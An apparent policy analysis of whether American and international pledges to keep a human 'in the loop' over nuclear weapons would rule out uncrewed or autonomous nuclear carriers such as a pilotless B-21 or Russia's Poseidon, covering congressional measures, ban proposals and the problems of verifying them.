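In 2025 the Air Force debated who should sit in the B-21's second seat. General Thomas Bussiere, who then led Global Strike Command, proposed a crew of one pilot and one weapon systems officer, who operates sensors and weapons, in a memo of 15 August that Aviation Week first reported. He argued that the B-21 would need someone who could manage electronic warfare and replan a mission in combat, as well as people who could fly. Lieutenant General Scott Pleus, the Air Force's acting vice chief of staff, told TWZ that the memo was "pre-decisional".

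TWZ read the proposal as a strong hint that the bomber was already highly automated, because one pilot would need help on long flights. The inference is reasonable but indirect. The weapon systems officer could have learned to land the aircraft in an emergency, and software that helps a tired pilot is far less capable than software that can fly an entire bombing mission.

In July 2026, the Air Force chose a crew of two pilots for the B-21. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Air force announces B-21 Raider crew complement*, this crew "optimally supports the aircraft's mission profile", and some weapon systems officers will retrain as pilots so that the service keeps their combat experience. General Stephen Davis, Bussiere's successor, had said in January that the choice was still open. He noted that the Air Force had debated the same question for the B-2 and chosen two pilots, partly because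 the aircraft was expensive and the fleet small. Trevithick (2026), in *USAF Decides Against Flying B-21 Raiders With Just One Pilot*, expects two pilots to be aboard when the first B-21 arrives at Ellsworth Air Force Base in South Dakota, where the Air Force aims to start fielding the bomber in 2027.

The announcement settles the normal crew for the bomber's first years, and the retraining scheme suggests the Air Force expects to need those pilots for some time. But even the rejected proposal would have kept two people aboard. The announcement does not mention uncrewed flight or nuclear missions, so the Air Force could later add an uncrewed mode for some sorties without contradicting it. Trevithick thinks automation in the design might eventually allow uncrewed flight, but finds it unclear whether the Air Force might return even to flights with a single pilot.

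### What the 2022 promise covers

The main American promise on human control comes from the U.S. Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review*, a statement of nuclear policy under President Biden. Under the review, as quoted in the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, the United States promises to keep a human "in the loop" during "all actions critical to informing and executing" presidential decisions to "initiate and terminate" the use of nuclear weapons.

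"Informing" seems to cover what reaches the president before a decision, such as satellite warnings, intelligence assessments and recommended responses. Depp and Scharre ask whether an officer could simply hand the president an algorithm's recommendation to attack, or would have to understand the data and reach an independent judgement. They give the example of software that detects a missile being fuelled. A human analyst reads the screen in either case, but one who sees "fueling" may look for more information, whereas "preparing to launch" already contains a conclusion that might be wrong.

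The military's use of AI is already making this part of the promise harder to keep. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* quotes the head of US Strategic Command, which oversees American nuclear forces, as saying in March 2026 that AI and machine learning "are now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission". That is compatible with the promise if people examine what the software produces, but the published sentence does not specify how closely they must do so.

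"Executing" covers what happens after the president decides. Officers transmit the order, other officers check that it is genuine, and somebody arms and releases the weapon. It matters which of these actions are "critical", and Depp and Scharre note that the word might cover only what happens immediately around the president or might extend further down the chain of command. The Pentagon's 2012 definition of "in the loop" does not settle this, because it concerns only targets and offers little guidance on a machine that relays an order or checks a code.

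The word "terminate" does not necessarily rule out drones, even though a president could not call off a strike by one that had lost its link. A president cannot recall a ballistic missile after launch either, and the United States kept its missiles when it adopted this language. The word is more naturally read as requiring that people be involved in carrying out an order to stop, where stopping is still possible.

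### Three ways to fly a B-21

Suppose a B-21 with two pilots is on patrol with a nuclear bomb. The president orders a strike, and the pilots check the order, arm the bomb and release it. Humans carry out every step that could reasonably count as critical to executing the decision, so this half of the promise is easily met. The other half, which covers informing the decision, could still fail if the president ordered the strike because of an automated warning that nobody had examined.

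If the pilots were in a ground station and everything else stayed the same, including the president's sole authority over release, people would still perform the same actions, but over a satellite link. The review requires a human in the process but not on board, so its wording would permit this aircraft.

An autonomous B-21 on patrol is harder to judge, because whether it meets the promise depends on its instructions. Suppose it circles until officers transmit a presidential order to strike a named target, then flies there and releases the bomb without further help. It probably meets the promise too, because a person has selected the target and authorised the attack, and a cruise missile also flies and arms itself after launch. However, the aircraft's software would now check the order by itself. If that check is a critical action, a strict reader could say that a human has to make it. The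 Pentagon has not published a ruling on this.

If the same aircraft has instructions to attack when it receives no messages for six hours, it is a version of a dead hand, because a human has set the conditions but software determines whether they have been met. Depp and Scharre think current policy appears to prohibit such systems, but they want the United States to reject them explicitly.

The review therefore rules out, at most, some ways of programming an uncrewed bomber. The same is true of the large uncrewed undersea vehicles the United States is developing, which Depp and Scharre say could carry weapons. They want the Pentagon to close this gap with a separate rule against placing nuclear weapons on any recoverable uncrewed platform.

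### The 2026 restatement

The Trump administration repeated the promise in May 2026, in its national report to the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In the passage quoted by the Arms Control Association, the administration said the United States would "retain – in all cases – a human 'in the loop'" in "informing and executing the President's decisions to initiate or terminate" nuclear use. The promise is harder to drop now that more than one administration has made it.

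The 2026 version leaves out "all actions critical to". This might strengthen the promise, since officials could no longer exempt an action by calling it uncritical. It might also weaken the promise, because the 2022 sentence required a human for every critical action, while the 2026 sentence could be read as requiring one only at some point in informing the president and at some point in carrying out the decision. The administration may also have shortened the sentence without meaning to change the promise. Neither reading requires a crew, and the remotely piloted B-21 would satisfy both.

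The report and the review state executive policy, which a president can change without asking Congress. The Arms Control Association (2026) reported in August that the Pentagon was planning new guidance on nuclear employment, with more emphasis on tactical weapons and limited strikes. If the administration wanted a rule on uncrewed platforms, that guidance would be an obvious place for it.

### What Congress has done

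A law would be harder to reverse. Congress has passed laws on the bomber's nuclear role and on artificial intelligence in nuclear decisions, but none of the measures below connects the two.

| Measure | What it governs | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|
| Defence authorisation act for fiscal 2013 | The platform: the new bomber must be able to carry nuclear weapons | Yes |
| Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act (2023) | Launch decisions | No, because it never became law |
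| Section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025 | The execution of launch decisions | It is law, but as a statement of policy |
| Committee reports on the fiscal 2027 defence bills | Neither: they ask for information on reducing nuclear risks | They direct reporting and briefings only |

A bipartisan group of representatives introduced the Block Nuclear Launch Act in April 2023. As Depp and Scharre describe it, the bill would have denied funding to any system that launches nuclear weapons without "meaningful human control". That would have been a strong restriction, because the Pentagon cannot lawfully spend money in ways Congress has forbidden. But the bill covered only launches, so the Air Force could still have bought an uncrewed B-21 and sent it on patrol with a nuclear bomb, as long as a person kept meaningful control of the release. The bill lapsed when that Congress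 ended in January 2025.

Congress has legislated on human control before. During work on the Strategic Defense Initiative in the 1980s, it required an "affirmative human decision at an appropriate level of authority" for strategic missile defence systems. Depp and Scharre suggest using this requirement as a model for nuclear weapons. A similar law would make human authorisation a legal duty, but a remote pilot's commander could satisfy it as easily as an officer in a cockpit.

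Section 1638 is weaker. Congress declared that the use of artificial intelligence "should not compromise" the rule that carrying out a presidential decision on nuclear weapons takes "positive human actions". The word "should" makes this guidance, and unlike the 2023 bill, the sentence does not bar funding. The passage on human action is also narrower than the 2022 review, because it covers carrying out the president's decisions but not informing them. "Positive human actions" suggests that a person must act, which would be hard to reconcile with a drone that attacks when its orders stop. But an officer pressing a release button in a ground station would meet the requirement.

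More recent proposals focus on relations with other nuclear powers. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), updated on 19 November, lists a House committee's request for a Pentagon report on its arms control work and a Senate committee's request for a briefing on risk reduction with Russia and China. It also lists a bill to give the State Department's National and Nuclear Risk Reduction Center a basis in law, and resolutions calling for talks with both countries. None of these would decide whether an uncrewed aircraft may carry a nuclear weapon. The list covers risk reduction, so it might omit a bill specifically about artificial intelligence in nuclear command.

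## International commitments and proposals for a ban

The other nuclear powers have made promises much like the American one, about who decides to use a nuclear weapon or about human control in general. None of these promises requires a person aboard the vehicle that carries the weapon. The few proposals that deal with vehicles come from researchers, and no nuclear power is known to have adopted one.

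### What the nuclear powers have promised

In its defence AI strategy of June 2022, Britain promised that "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times", regardless of how it used AI. Two months later, Britain, France and the United States submitted a joint working paper to the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. They committed to human control in all actions "critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions concerning nuclear weapons employment", as quoted by the Arms Control Association. A working paper is not legally binding. France cited the commitment again in its report to the 2026 conference, so France presumably still stands by it.

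The British sentence covers the weapons at all times, while the joint one covers only decisions about them. Political control probably means that ministers hold the authority to use the weapons, since Britain evidently counts its missile submarines as under political control even though they spend months on patrol without transmitting. Ministers could also hold that authority over a drone, so one that lost its link with two bombs aboard would probably not breach the commitment.

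China made its clearest statement in November 2024, when Xi Jinping and President Biden affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This was a political statement, not a treaty, and it covers only the decision. In a white paper on arms control a year later, China said it was essential that "all relevant weapons systems are under human control to prevent unauthorized actions". That wording covers the weapon as well as the decision, and would be hard to reconcile with a nuclear-armed drone that nobody could contact. But the white paper does not define "relevant" or "control", and an officer steering a bomber by satellite could reasonably claim to control it.

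Russia has been more guarded. In a comment to the United Nations in December 2024, it called human control of weapons that use AI "an important constraint" but opposed putting terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements, because international law does not clearly define them. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) reports that in the same month the commander of Russia's land-based missile forces said that replacing a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons was "currently impractical". That was a judgement about technology and could change. In its report to the 2026 treaty conference, Russia said that it ensures human involvement and judgement "play a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons", with strict oversight by its leaders. The English text is an unofficial machine translation,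 so its exact wording may not be reliable. Even so, Poseidon would be compatible with this statement as long as Russia's leaders ordered each launch.

India said in February 2026 that its decisions on nuclear weapons "will remain under human control". Pakistan says it supports the principle and urges nuclear-weapon states to endorse it. In October 2025, Su and colleagues found no clear official position from Israel or North Korea.

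### Summits, votes and a failed conference

Larger meetings have mostly repeated the 2022 wording. In September 2024 South Korea hosted a summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). Its non-binding outcome document, the Blueprint for Action, called it "especially crucial" to keep human control of the same "critical" actions. The United States, Britain, France and Pakistan endorsed it. China and India did not, although India had argued elsewhere that human judgement over autonomous weapons is essential (Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, SIPRI, 2026). At the next summit, in Spain in February 2026, the United States also declined to endorse the declaration.

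Some states without nuclear weapons dislike the principle for a different reason. The United States considered including a sentence on human control of nuclear use in its 2023 Political Declaration on military AI, but left it out when it sought other countries' support. Su and colleagues report that officials from non-nuclear states worried, in closed meetings, that such language might legitimise nuclear use as long as a human ordered it. They could object to a ban on nuclear-armed drones on the same grounds, since it would imply that crewed nuclear bombers are acceptable.

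On 1 December 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23 on AI in nuclear command by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions (UN General Assembly, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*, 2025). In the operative text, the Assembly demands "human control and oversight" over the "command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons" (reprinted in James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, *NPT Briefing Book 2026*, 2026). Resolutions of this kind do not bind states. *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) reports that all the nuclear weapons states abstained or voted against, and links this to long-standing concerns about outside regulation of nuclear use.

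The United States voted no, despite its promise to keep a human in the loop. This may be partly because the promise covers the president's decisions, whereas the resolution covers entire command systems, where the US military already uses AI. The American delegation did explain its objection to a companion resolution on military AI in general, warning of "the unwelcome and unhelpful path of creating a global governance regime", as quoted in the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. That resolution passed by 167 votes to 5, and the United Nations lists the opponents as Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States. It only arranged informal discussions in Geneva. A government that opposes even such discussions is unlikely to accept a UN ban on uncrewed nuclear platforms, though it might accept a narrower deal with one rival.

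The Non-Proliferation Treaty conference, held in New York from 27 April to 22 May 2026, offered another opportunity for agreement. An American official said there that Washington had sent Russia and China detailed proposals on transparency, risk reduction and nuclear testing. *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* (Davenport, 2026) reports that diplomats could not confirm that a written proposal existed. The conference ended without agreement on an outcome document (Perry World House, *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape*, 2026). The pledges on human control in the national reports to the conference therefore remain statements by individual governments.

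The United States and China have continued to discuss AI. After Xi visited the White House in September 2026, China said in its account of the meeting that "AI must be kept under human control". The United States announced in its account a dialogue on "super intelligence" and a channel for reporting incidents, with the next exchange due by November. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) describes these arrangements as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps to make rivals more transparent to each other, and says they have no means of verification or enforcement. Neither side is reported to have raised nuclear-armed drones, though a channel for AI incidents would be a natural way to report a drone that had stopped responding.

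### Proposals that name the vehicle

Depp and Scharre want a rule against putting nuclear weapons on recoverable uncrewed platforms. It would begin as a public declaration by the Pentagon, which could make it alone and immediately. The United States could then try to persuade other governments to adopt the same rule.

Thomas Shugart, a retired US Navy submarine officer, proposed in *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024) that the United States and China negotiate a rule against using "uncrewed ships, aircraft, or undersea vessels to carry, deploy, or employ nuclear weapons". The report, written for the Center for a New American Security, is about preventing accidents between American and Chinese drones. Its other proposed measures cover matters such as radio frequencies and safe distances. Either country could exempt its uncrewed systems from these other measures at any time and for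 as long as it needed, but not from the measures on nuclear weapons.

Su and colleagues suggest an international ban on "autonomous nuclear weapon systems". They add that the ban might have to cover every platform that can carry both nuclear and conventional weapons, because a government could otherwise evade it by calling its drones conventional.

These wordings give different results for the same weapons.

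| Wording | Nuclear cruise missile | Optionally crewed bomber | Poseidon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons (Biden and Xi) | Allowed if a person orders the launch | Allowed with or without a crew if a person orders the strike | Allowed if a person orders the launch |
| No nuclear weapons on recoverable uncrewed platforms (Depp and Scharre) | Allowed | Barred only when it flies without a crew | Allowed unless it can come home |
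| No nuclear weapons on uncrewed ships, aircraft or undersea vessels (Shugart, for CNAS) | Unclear, because it is arguably an uncrewed aircraft | Barred only when it flies without a crew | Barred if it counts as a vessel, but Russia would not be a party |
| No autonomous nuclear weapon systems (Su and colleagues) | Depends on the definition of "autonomous" | Barred if software flies it, perhaps allowed if a remote pilot does | Probably barred |

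In ordinary English, a cruise missile is an uncrewed aircraft because it has wings and a jet engine. Shugart surely did not mean to abolish cruise missiles, so a treaty would need an exception for them. Depp and Scharre avoid this problem by using the word "recoverable", but some small loitering munitions can already return if they find no target. CNAS cites the Israeli Rotem, which its operator can call back. A nuclear version would be both a delivery vehicle and a recoverable platform. The word "recoverable" would also exempt the circling missile that Ford imagined.

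Depp and Scharre argue that safety requires "direct, physical human control over nuclear weapons" until somebody decides to strike. Taken literally, this would rule out American land-based missiles, which stand in unoccupied silos miles from their launch crews. Their reasoning suggests a more workable wording, which might say that no state will send out a nuclear weapon on an uncrewed vehicle until an authorised person has ordered a strike on a particular target.

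The wording would allow an ordinary cruise missile but ban both a drone bomber on patrol and the circling missile. It would allow Poseidon if Russia launched it only to attack. It would also let an uncrewed bomber fly a strike that the president had already ordered, which Depp and Scharre would forbid. Its main weakness is that it depends on a vehicle's orders, which nobody outside the government concerned can see.

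### What an inspector could check

CNAS separates the facts about drones that a rival could readily check from those it could not. Visual inspection might show whether some drones are armed and with what kind of weapon, and other sensors can track a drone's position and speed. It is hard to tell from outside whether a drone is flying itself or has a remote pilot, because the difference lies mostly in software. CNAS also considers it hard to verify whether a drone is carrying a nuclear weapon.

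Shugart advises governments to focus on rules they can verify, since unverifiable ones create suspicion between rivals, but the nuclear rule he recommends cannot be verified. An expert interviewed for the report also pointed out that the Pentagon has a long-standing policy of not discussing whether nuclear weapons are aboard a specific ship, submarine or aircraft. Inspecting a single drone would break that policy, though a general promise about all drones need not.

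Optionally crewed bombers are the hardest case for inspectors, because a cockpit and seats do not prove that a crew will be aboard on a given flight. Inspectors could more easily check for nuclear equipment. Under New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, the United States removed this equipment from some of its B-52s, and Russian inspectors were entitled to examine the result. A similar rule could bar nuclear fittings from every aircraft that can fly without a crew. The United States would then have to give up either the B-21's uncrewed option or its nuclear role. Even under such a rule, a government could keep an uncrewed mode secret, since an aircraft with the necessary software might look identical to one without it.

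China's views on verification add a political obstacle. According to CNAS, Chinese experts tend to think that verification favours the stronger side, and China wants trust before inspections, whereas Western governments usually hope that inspections will build trust. China also prefers multilateral verification to the bilateral kind that Shugart's agreement would need.

A rule that nobody can fully verify may still be useful, because intelligence agencies might notice a state preparing to rely on nuclear-armed drones. The state would have to train ground crews, build warhead storage at the drones' bases and practise loading the weapons. A single drone loaded in secret during a war would be much harder to detect.

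### Poseidon and the existing treaties

New START expired on 5 February 2026 without a successor. Its limits covered heavy bombers and long-range ballistic missiles based on land or submarines, so they did not apply to Poseidon. If either side thought a new kind of strategic weapon was emerging, it had only the right to discuss the matter in the treaty's consultative commission. An uncrewed B-21 would probably have counted as a heavy bomber, since the definition depended on range and armament, but the treaty would not have stopped the Air Force from flying it without a crew.

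The 1971 Seabed Treaty does not appear to cover Poseidon either. It forbids states to place nuclear weapons, or installations for launching them, on the ocean floor beyond a 12-mile coastal zone, whereas Poseidon travels through the water. If Russia parked one on the bottom to wait for orders, other governments could argue that it had placed a weapon there, and Russia could reply that submarines also rest on the bottom without breaking the treaty.

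The end of New START removed little direct restraint on uncrewed weapons. Inspections had stopped in 2020, and Russia had suspended its participation in 2023. The larger loss is a framework that the United States and Russia could have amended to cover Poseidon. They would now need to negotiate a new agreement. The United States wants China included, but China broke off nuclear risk-reduction talks in July 2024 because of American arms sales to Taiwan. Perry World House thinks rebuilding the old treaty-based approach is unlikely to work with three nuclear "peers", and that AI in nuclear forces may be a more promising subject for agreement than other nuclear questions.

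### Who would agree, and would the promise hold?

Russia has already built submarines for Poseidon and is unlikely to give the weapon up in exchange for a ban on aircraft it does not have. Negotiators could exclude Poseidon by limiting the ban to recoverable vehicles, but that would exempt the uncrewed nuclear weapon closest to service. They could also exclude it by accepting a Russian statement that it would be launched only to attack. That would at least put on record that Russia does not intend to send Poseidon on patrol, which its government has never clearly said. An agreement between only the United States and China would avoid the problem but do nothing about Poseidon.

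States with small or vulnerable arsenals may want to keep the option of nuclear-armed drones. They are a poor investment because a state could lose contact with them in a war, but a government with no better way to protect its weapons may still want them. A rule agreed by the United States and China would not bind such states, which may have more reason than either country to build the drones.

Even governments that agreed might not keep their word in a crisis. Shugart tested his wider package in a tabletop exercise designed with Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution, one of the researchers behind the war games on nuclear command systems. The scenario, described in Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon*, was set six years in the future. China pressed into waters and airspace that the Philippines also claimed, the United States sent a carrier group to support its ally,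 and both powers deployed large numbers of uncrewed aircraft, ships and small submarines.

The participating experts concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt the rules even if China rejected them or agreed and then ignored them. But according to *Uncrewed but Confident* (Shugart, 2024), the exercise suggested that the rules might do little in a full-blown crisis. Each side might deliberately use drones to pressure the other, because losing a machine is less provocative than losing a crew. Shugart calls this a "half-rung" on the ladder of escalation.

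That finding is little evidence of how leaders would treat the nuclear provision. They might set aside a rule on safe distances because they can readily accept losing an ordinary drone. Losing one with two thermonuclear bombs aboard would be much more serious, so they would have less reason to abandon the nuclear rule just to gain an intermediate step in escalation. They might still abandon it if they feared a first strike and wanted their weapons off the ground.

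Similar agreements have a mixed record. The 1972 US-Soviet agreement on incidents at sea reduced collisions, but Soviet warships still bumped American ones in the 1980s. India and China had agreed to limit weapons along their border, but in 2020 their soldiers killed one another there, mostly with fists and clubs. CNAS suggests that the limits may have prevented more deaths. It also warns that a violation during a crisis could give the other side a reason to escalate, leaving both worse off than with no agreement.

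These difficulties are the main argument for a declaration by the United States alone, which would need neither Russian consent nor inspectors. Shugart told Breaking Defense that Washington would not be giving much away, because it would probably program its drones to follow his safety rules anyway. The same seems true of the nuclear rule, since the Air Force plans to fly the B-21 with two pilots. Giving up so little is also a weakness. CNAS (2023) described commitments of this kind as "time and circumstance dependent", made while the American military sees no rival fielding such weapons and feels no need for them. A later president could withdraw the declaration, and Shugart concedes that China might be more suspicious of rules the United States had written first.

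Depp and Scharre cite as a precedent the United States' 2022 pledge not to carry out destructive tests of ground-launched anti-satellite missiles, which create debris. More than 30 governments have since made the same pledge, but Russia, China and India, the other countries that have destroyed satellites with such missiles, have not. A declaration on nuclear-armed drones might spread in the same way, first among states that never planned to build them. It would most surely affect American engineers, who would know before they finished an uncrewed mode for the B-21 that the mode did not have to include arming a nuclear bomb.
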